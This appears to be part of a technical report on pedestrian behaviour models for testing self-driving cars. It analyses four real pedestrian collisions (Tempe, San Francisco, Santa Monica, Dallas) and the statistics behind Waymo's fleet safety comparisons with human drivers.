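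### Crossing speed, accepted gaps and sudden entry

For a crosswalk simulation, the most useful measurements of pedestrians are how fast they cross, what gaps in traffic they accept and how often they enter the road suddenly. All three need to be measured in the same people. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide in 2.5 seconds, and one who walks at 1.0 metre per second takes 3.5 seconds. If both step out when the next car is three seconds away, the faster one has left the lane when it arrives and the slower one is still in it. If slow walkers wait for longer gaps, such encounters are rare, and a model that draws speed and gap independently produces too many of them. A model that gives everyone the average speed produces none.

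Sudden entry is harder to measure because estimating its probability requires counting the people who stayed on the pavement as well as those who ran into the road. A video of 50 people who ran into the road is not enough on its own. Crash records are also insufficient, since they leave out sudden entries that ended safely.

Children's movements need to be measured separately from adults'. If the car's path begins 1.5 metres from the kerb, an adult who walks off the kerb at 1.4 metres per second reaches it in 1.1 seconds, while the crosswalk car travels 12 metres. A child who runs at 3 metres per second reaches it in half a second, while the car travels 5.6 metres. In a model fitted mainly to adults, the child's run appears as an extreme acceleration, so a search for the most likely failure will rank a collision with that child far below collisions that may be rarer.

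Public datasets are too small to show how often such events happen. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes total 5.6 hours. If a child runs out in front of the car once in every 100 hours of driving, there is a 95 per cent chance that the dataset contains no example. Finding no example in 5.6 hours shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it happens less often than about once every two hours. A smooth distribution fitted to ordinary crossings will still give an estimate for the rare event, but that estimate comes from the shape of the curve rather than from any observation.

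Large fleets can record far more hours, but old recordings cannot show how people will respond to a new kind of car. The pedestrians in most recordings faced human drivers. With no driver to look at, some people may wait longer before crossing. Others may learn that the car always brakes for them and start stepping out in front of it. Both responses may change as the cars become familiar, so a model fitted in the first month of a service could be wrong a year later.

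A tester can find out how much this matters before the data exist. If the car is safe when pedestrians accept gaps of 3 seconds, the tester can repeat the simulation with gaps of 2.5 and 2 seconds. At 11.17 metres per second, the three gaps correspond to 33.5, 27.9 and 22.3 metres. A car that needs 12.6 metres to stop, including a response time of 0.2 seconds, can stop in time in all three cases. If a persistent miss delays its response by another second, it needs 23.8 metres and hits a pedestrian who accepts the 2-second gap.

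## What investigations of real pedestrian collisions found

Investigators of a real collision work backwards from the outcome, using video, physical evidence and the car's log of what its software detected and decided. The public records of four American collisions between 2018 and 2026 range from a full federal report to a police statement in the local press.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame.

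The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second) on a dry, lit road with a limit of 45. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away with nothing blocking the view. The software then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
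| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, could get the goal of following that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it had no record of the woman's movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a pedestrian's measured speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as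 a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, Uber's design held back the brakes for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms causing hard braking. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Because it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

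The late prediction mattered more than the one-second delay. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would have hit her at about 18 miles per hour. But Uber also limited how fast braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and would have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, would have been early enough, because the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 to stop within those limits.

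Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn, and it switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the pedestrian's crossing the road while impaired by drugs.

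Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking system active, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Both companies were testing their own products on a crash they already knew about, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the results are probably optimistic.

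Adding noise to the woman's measured position would not have revealed the defect. The car reported no sensor failures, and she simply kept walking. In the crosswalk model of Koren and colleagues, the planner always receives the correct label, pedestrian, so the model bypasses the labeling software, where the problem began. The changing labels came from the system under test, not its environment. To reproduce them, a tester would have to run the complete software on sensor data or use a perception error model that includes wrong labels.

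Wrong labels, like missed detections, can persist. The woman's label changed at least seven times, probably because a person walking beside a bicycle resembles more than one class. A model that treated these changes as independent would greatly underestimate the probability of the collision.

A tester with the complete software in the simulator would hardly have needed a search for failures, because a few runs with someone pushing a bicycle across the road could have exposed the fault. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, so the situation was also foreseeable.

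### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) gave a state regulator the results of an investigation by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two firms' timelines and criticised the car's design.

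The woman entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there, and its driver later fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is accelerating through about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
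| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres before the point of impact. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. |

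The Cruise car was tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Almost five seconds before its own impact, it had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path conflicted with the car's own, not whether the two might hit each other. The car lost track of the woman two seconds before impact and classified her only intermittently after that. It braked because something was occupying the road ahead.

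Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. A car that waited for her to land would therefore have had no time for processing, but one that responded to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. That does not follow from its calculation, since a computer can respond in a fraction of a second.

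The conclusion is more reasonable for a human driver. Exponent assumed that people take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time. An investigator who judged the Cruise car against a human reference driver would therefore probably have excused it, even though the car could have done much better.

Koopman also criticises the car's approach to the crosswalk. Its speed more than doubled while the woman was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She had left the lane by then, but the extra speed gave the car less time to respond when she came back. He points out that California's traffic code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or take other action to protect them.

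The dragging had separate causes. Just before impact, the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar, and the software's estimate of her position was wrong. The collision detector therefore registered a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over to the edge of the road. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the edge of that lane, so it drove on. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

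The car stopped because her body interfered with one of its wheels and the software registered a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of failing to disclose the second movement, which it said had increased the risk of further injury. Cruise's first mandatory report to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also left out the dragging. A researcher who relied on that report would have recorded an ordinary collision and missed the most serious defect. Cruise later recalled 950 cars.

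The later investigation also has limits. Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. The timings come largely from video and vehicle data, so they are more reliable than the conclusions.

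The crosswalk model could not have produced the second impact or the dragging. It has no second vehicle, and its pedestrians move only through small accelerations. If the Nissan brought the woman up to its own speed of 9.7 metres per second within a tenth of a second, she accelerated at about 97 metres per second squared, which is hundreds of standard deviations in the 2018 experiment. A simulated run also normally ends when the car hits someone, so it would not reach the dragging. Testers already simulate sensor errors like the wrong position estimate, but this one did its worst damage after the impact.

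### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the child suddenly came out from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) reports that NHTSA also initially described the SUV as double-parked.

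The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), based on video from a school security camera and the Waymo car, differ from the early accounts. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth by the right rear door, on the far side from the Waymo car, went round the front, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and a large SUV ahead of it. This may be the SUV in the early accounts, but the NTSB describes it as stopped in the queue.

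This difference affects how foreseeable the crossing was. A double-parked vehicle hides whatever is behind it, but cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time also contain children who may get out. The Waymo car had just dropped off its own passenger in front of the school. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour in a school zone with a limit of 25, and about 12 metres earlier it had left a zone with a limit of 15. Its speeds before and after braking allow a rough estimate of whether it would have hit the girl at 15 miles per hour. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. If the Waymo car had begun braking at the same point and at the same rate, it would have stopped in time from any speed below √253, or 15.9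 miles per hour. At 15 miles per hour, it would have stopped just short of the girl. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes take effect, which would have added a little to the margin.

This calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car. If the car had been travelling more slowly well before she ran out, it would have been farther back at that moment and might have reached the spot after she had crossed. She came from the left and was hit near the right headlight, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. The choice of approach speed therefore mattered, even though the speed was legal. Slowing down beside every queue would delay journeys, but driving two miles per hour slower near a school at drop-off time would add very little delay.

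*Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica* (Cota-Robles, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car braked faster than a human could have. Waymo says its model shows that an attentive driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour, compared with 6 for the car. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared from 17 miles per hour, the driver would have to respond about 0.3 seconds later than the car to produce that difference. Such a delay is plausible, and an impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

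But a reference driver model normally starts from the same position and speed as the car it replaces. If Waymo used its model this way, the comparison measures how well the car responded after the girl appeared, but not whether a careful driver would have been travelling at 17 miles per hour. Suppose the car took 0.2 seconds to respond and a human would have taken 0.5. A human approaching at 12 miles per hour would still have stopped before reaching her.

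NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, on 28 January 2026. According to EVMagz (2026), the agency is assessing whether the car drove cautiously enough given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. In early September 2026, the NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and had not determined a probable cause.

A model of pedestrian movement could have produced this collision more easily than the other three. The collision requires only a vehicle that blocks the view and a child who runs, with no sensor error. A search based on the 2018 crosswalk model would still rank it too low, and under the simplified fault rules that Corso and colleagues used, the car might not be at fault at all. A simulation that begins when the child appears would also leave out the choice of approach speed, so the tester should start it at the previous junction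 or earlier.

### Dallas, August 2026

The facts of the most recent case are much less certain. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* relays the Dallas police's account. Just after 11:30 p.m. on a Friday, a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a vehicle travelling southwest hit him and pushed him into a Waymo car going the other way. Both vehicles stopped, and the first driver cooperated with the police. The man died in hospital.

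Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, writes that the first impact threw the man into the path of the Waymo car, which was unoccupied and had slowed. The "not at fault" in the headline is the publication's judgment, not an official finding. Westword, a Denver newspaper, apparently describes the same collision but reports that the man's body was thrown into the side of the Waymo car. The police wording in FOX 4's report is consistent with either account.

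The difference matters for judging the car. If the man struck its side, earlier braking might have changed where he struck it but could not reliably have prevented contact. If he landed in front of it, the outcome depended on how far ahead he landed and how fast the car was going. At 30 miles per hour, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 15.5 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in about 1.2 seconds. In San Francisco, the corresponding time was 0.78 seconds, though at a lower speed.

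Until investigators publish the car's data, several questions remain open:

- how fast the two vehicles were travelling
- how much time passed between the two impacts
- when the Waymo car detected the man and why it slowed
- which impact caused the fatal injuries

It is therefore too early to say whether a better automated driver could have prevented the second impact. There is also no evidence yet that sensor noise contributed.

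### Collisions started by another driver

In the San Francisco and Dallas collisions, a human driver hit the pedestrian first. Simulations that model other vehicles usually let them endanger the car under test, but a simulation can reproduce these collisions only if those vehicles can also hit pedestrians. The simulator must then calculate where the impact throws the pedestrian and continue the run.

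A tester can start the simulation a few seconds before the first collision, instead of waiting for one to occur by chance, and vary the speeds, the positions and the direction in which the person falls. Suppose a nearby driver hits a pedestrian once in every 100 million miles that the automated car travels (an invented figure). If the automated car then hits the same person in 20 per cent of simulated cases, these second impacts occur once every 500 million miles. If braking at the first sign of trouble reduces the share to 2 per cent, they occur once every 5 billion miles. About 5,000 runs are enough to estimate even the lower share to within 10 per cent. The tester must get the rate of first collisions from crash records.

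The same method works for what happens after contact. A tester could define the failure event as any movement of the car while a person is underneath it. Each run would begin at the moment of impact, with the person in a random position and a random error in the car's estimate of that position. In San Francisco, the wrong position estimate and the faulty map both contributed to the dragging, so the tester would need to vary the map as well.

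A search that ranks complete trajectories by likelihood would still place these collisions low, because the first impact is so rare. Rules that filter collisions by fault would probably exclude them, because another driver started them. But the Cruise car could have prevented the second impact and the dragging, so engineers have good reason to examine these cases separately, even if they add little to the overall collision rate.

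### Mechanism, frequency and selection

A good investigation can show in detail how a collision happened. The Tempe log shows that the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, and Exponent's analysis traces the dragging to a wrong position and a wrong map. One case is enough to prove that such a failure can happen, and it gives engineers a specific defect to repair. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, to allow for people crossing between junctions, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the impact speed.

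Investigators have a harder time establishing whether a single change would have prevented the crash, because they cannot rerun it. They depend on simulations like those of Volvo and Uber, which rely on the usual assumptions about sensors and pedestrians. Volvo's simulated car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations, but nobody measured how often each variation occurs, so the result does not imply an 85 per cent chance of avoiding such crashes in general.

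One collision is also very little evidence of how often collisions happen, even when the amount of driving is known. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If those runs were independent and equally risky, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fatal collision rate would be from one in 2 million runs to one in 9,000. The runs were not equally risky, because the software and the crew changed over time. Choosing this route because a crash happened there also biases the estimated rate upwards.

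Severe or unusual collisions attract the most attention, which distorts the picture of causes. Suppose that 90 of 100 collisions involve late braking and 10 involve the car misreading the collision, and that investigators examine only those with serious injuries. If 1 per cent of the late-braking collisions and 50 per cent of the misread ones cause serious injuries, investigators will see about one late-braking case for every five or six misread collisions. They will be right that misreading is dangerous, but might wrongly infer that it is more common than late braking.

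Similarly, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says the Uber and Cruise crashes may not represent the wider record of automated cars. The Santa Monica collision caused only minor injuries but drew two federal investigations, presumably because it involved a child near a school. Companies mostly do not publish their records of near misses. No nationwide US law requires companies to report how many miles their automated cars drive, so outsiders often cannot calculate a collision rate even when they know how many people the cars have hit.

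## What fleet records show about pedestrian collisions

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate a collision rate for its fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, or one every 39 million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes that were the pedestrian's fault.

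Waymo's researchers found 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes over the first 56.7 million miles than the human benchmark, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo has to file with NHTSA. Waymo publishes the report numbers, so others can repeat the count, but the mileage comes from Waymo alone.

The main independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurers' institute IIHS. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's crash rate with the rate for human drivers in police records from the same urban areas.

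| Comparison | Driverless miles | Pedestrian crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer (84% to 97% fewer) |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220.6 million | 6 | 81 | 93% fewer (84% to 97% fewer) |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 50 million | 1 | 4.2 | 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) |

The intervals in the first two rows are calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, and treat the expected number as known. The IIHS result is compatible with no improvement, since a fleet that hit pedestrians as often as human drivers do would have at most one such crash about 8 per cent of the time. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports Waymo's response that the study validates its earlier analysis. This is fair for injury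 crashes of all kinds, which IIHS found were 81 per cent lower and Waymo had found were 79 per cent lower, but the evidence for pedestrians still comes almost entirely from Waymo.

### How a human benchmark is built

A benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers under conditions as close as possible to the automated fleet's. To calculate its benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. For the pedestrian comparison, it counts crashes with any reported injury, from minor to fatal, for both human drivers and its own cars.

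Waymo then weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers have 0.6 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and 0.1 in the suburbs, and do 30 per cent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 0.25 per million miles. If the automated fleet does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 0.50, twice the human average.

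The last step corrects for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so each recorded crash represents 1/0.68, or 1.47, actual crashes. Without this correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven crashes would still be 89 per cent below that. The 32 per cent is a national estimate for all injury crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities.

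The two benchmarks for pedestrians are far apart. Waymo's works out at 0.34 crashes per million miles and the one from IIHS at 0.084, a quarter as high. IIHS did not correct for unreported crashes or weight its rate by where Waymo drives. The human rates for injury crashes of all kinds, per million miles, suggest where the gap comes from:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the correction | IIHS |
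|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The correction explains nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but a factor of 3.6 remains in San Francisco. The IIHS figure for San Francisco covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city during the study. Waymo's benchmark therefore probably represents the streets its cars used better, but it depends heavily on the weighting.

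At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had seven, which is 69 per cent fewer, with an interval from 37 to 88 per cent. This calculation is rough because it applies a rate from earlier years to a larger area and mixes two definitions of a crash. Still, it suggests that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers, even if the reduction is smaller than 93 per cent.

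### Criticisms of the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with current traffic shows how they change safety on today's roads. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Instead, it uses the NIEON model to compare its cars with such a driver in simulation.

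Another objection is that Waymo's new cars have expensive sensors, while the human average includes old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90 per cent fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This answers much of the objection about old cars, although the study gives no separate figure for pedestrians.

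Many of Waymo's cars also drive empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of automated cars from all operators with crashes of human-driven cars, and estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. In a pedestrian crash, the injured person is usually outside the car, so empty cars should have little effect on the count of seven.

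Some differences between the fleets are harder to adjust for. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match the fleets by time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results therefore provide little evidence about rural roads.

Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. The Cruise crash supports his point, because a table of injury crashes would count it once and leave out the dragging. Waymo says its published rates are not meant to prove that its cars are safe enough. It judges their safety before releasing new software, using separate tests and arguments.

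### Miles needed to show fewer deaths

Pedestrian deaths are much rarer than injuries. If a fleet kills pedestrians at a rate of r per mile and the deaths are independent, the probability of no deaths in M miles is

e^(−rM).

This probability falls to 5 per cent when rM = ln 20, or about 3. Driving 3/r miles without a death is therefore enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet's rate is below r.

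Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). With about 7,000 pedestrian deaths a year, the rate is 2.2 deaths per billion miles, or one every 460 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven about a fifth of that distance. It drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace the rest would take more than five years.

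Teoh and colleagues found no deaths of any kind in the federal reports on automated cars for July 2021 to December 2024. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death in crashes involving Waymo cars between June 2025 and May 2026, that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. If no pedestrian died in the remaining months either, Waymo's 271.3 million miles show only that its pedestrian death rate is below 11 per billion miles, a limit five times the national average.

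These figures do not include the man who died in Dallas in August 2026, because they end in June and do not cover Dallas. A later count that covered Dallas would have to include his death, whoever was at fault, because the human rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed rises from 3/r to 4.7/r, or about 2.2 billion miles.

Even a fleet whose true pedestrian death rate was half the national average would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test by driving 1.4 billion miles without killing a pedestrian.

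A local benchmark might reduce the distance needed, because the national average includes freeways and rural roads, where there are few pedestrians. If human drivers on the streets that Waymo uses kill pedestrians at three times the national average rate per mile (an invented figure), about 460 million miles without a death would be enough. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It combines deaths with serious injuries instead.

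### What happens when a car and a pedestrian make contact

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order* has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, with a written description of each. Early versions of the order covered even very light contact with a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues found 736 crashes on public roads in all companies' reports for July 2021 to December 2024, including cars with and without a human supervisor. Thirty-nine of the crashes involved contact with a pedestrian, and the researchers judged 33 of these too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

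In two of the other six, the automated car struck the pedestrian. In the remaining four, either the pedestrian struck the car or several vehicles were involved. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in two of the six.

There seems to be no published count of how many of the 39 cars were stopped, or how many contacts involved another vehicle. The automated car was stopped in 58 per cent of crashes of all types, but in many of those another vehicle ran into it, so the share for pedestrian crashes could be quite different. Six crashes are also too few to establish the usual mix. The car struck the pedestrian in two of the six, which is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 4 to 78 per cent.

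The companies write these descriptions themselves, which may affect who appears to have struck whom. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. The points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves, and people may misread them less often than the model does, but the true number of pedestrians struck by the car could still be higher than two.

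Simulated searches also find many failures caused by the pedestrian. In the experiment by Corso and colleagues, someone walked up to a stopped car in 25 of the failures. The federal reports suggest that such events are part of ordinary city driving, so finding them does not make the search unrealistic.

The 2018 crosswalk search mostly found moving cars hitting pedestrians, which is closer to the two crashes in the federal reports. Neither search found a case in which another vehicle hit the pedestrian first, as happened in San Francisco and Dallas. The IIHS categories cover the type of crash, its severity and who contributed to it, but not what the software detected, so they cannot show whether sensor errors cause as many collisions on the road as they do in the searches.

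Jang collected records of 2,450 separate crashes up to August 2026, about three times as many as in the years to 2024, so a larger classification is now possible. For each pedestrian contact, a researcher could record who was moving, whether the car was stopped and whether another vehicle was involved, and check the companies' descriptions against the recorded points of contact. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025, so the overall mix of crashes before that date is not directly comparable with the mix after it.

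### Testing a probability model against the fleet

Fleet records can show when a simulated collision rate is far too high. If the car in Delecki and colleagues' crosswalk simulation had one encounter every 20 miles, an invented figure, it would have about 800 collisions in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had seven collisions with an injury over the same distance. The simulated car's planner is too simple to be expected to match Waymo's, but Waymo could make the same comparison with its own simulator.

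Common events test a pedestrian model much more precisely than collisions do. Suppose a model predicts that someone steps out less than 15 metres ahead of the car once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure). In the 50.7 million miles Waymo drove in the second quarter of 2026, this would happen about 5,070 times, with a random variation of about 1.4 per cent. If the cars recorded 7,000 such events, the model would clearly be wrong. The same method works for hard braking, the gaps that pedestrians accept and how long the sensors lose track of someone.

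A model can pass this test and still be wrong about collisions. The frequency of close encounters is little guide to how often a long sensor failure coincides with one, and that combination may be what injures people. The company also has to check whether the two tend to occur together, for instance because parked vans both hide pedestrians and encourage them to step out.

Collision counts are too small to reveal most software changes. Waymo's total of pedestrian injury crashes rose from six to seven in the second quarter. At the long-term rate, the company would expect 1.3 such crashes in a quarter. If an update had doubled that rate, there would still have been a 26 per cent chance of one crash or none. To have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling, Waymo would need roughly 350 million miles with the same software, more than it has driven in total. Its published rates combine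 all software versions, and it says that dividing the miles further would weaken the statistics.

Collisions are also too rare to measure the risk in a new city quickly. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. At its average benchmark for the five cities, human drivers would have had about three pedestrian injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with none would barely distinguish Waymo's cars from human drivers. The simulator has to predict the risk before the cars arrive. Data from the first months of service can test its assumptions about pedestrians long before there are enough collisions to test the predicted rate. Outsiders could check those predictions if companies published how often close encounters and hard braking occur for each city and software version.
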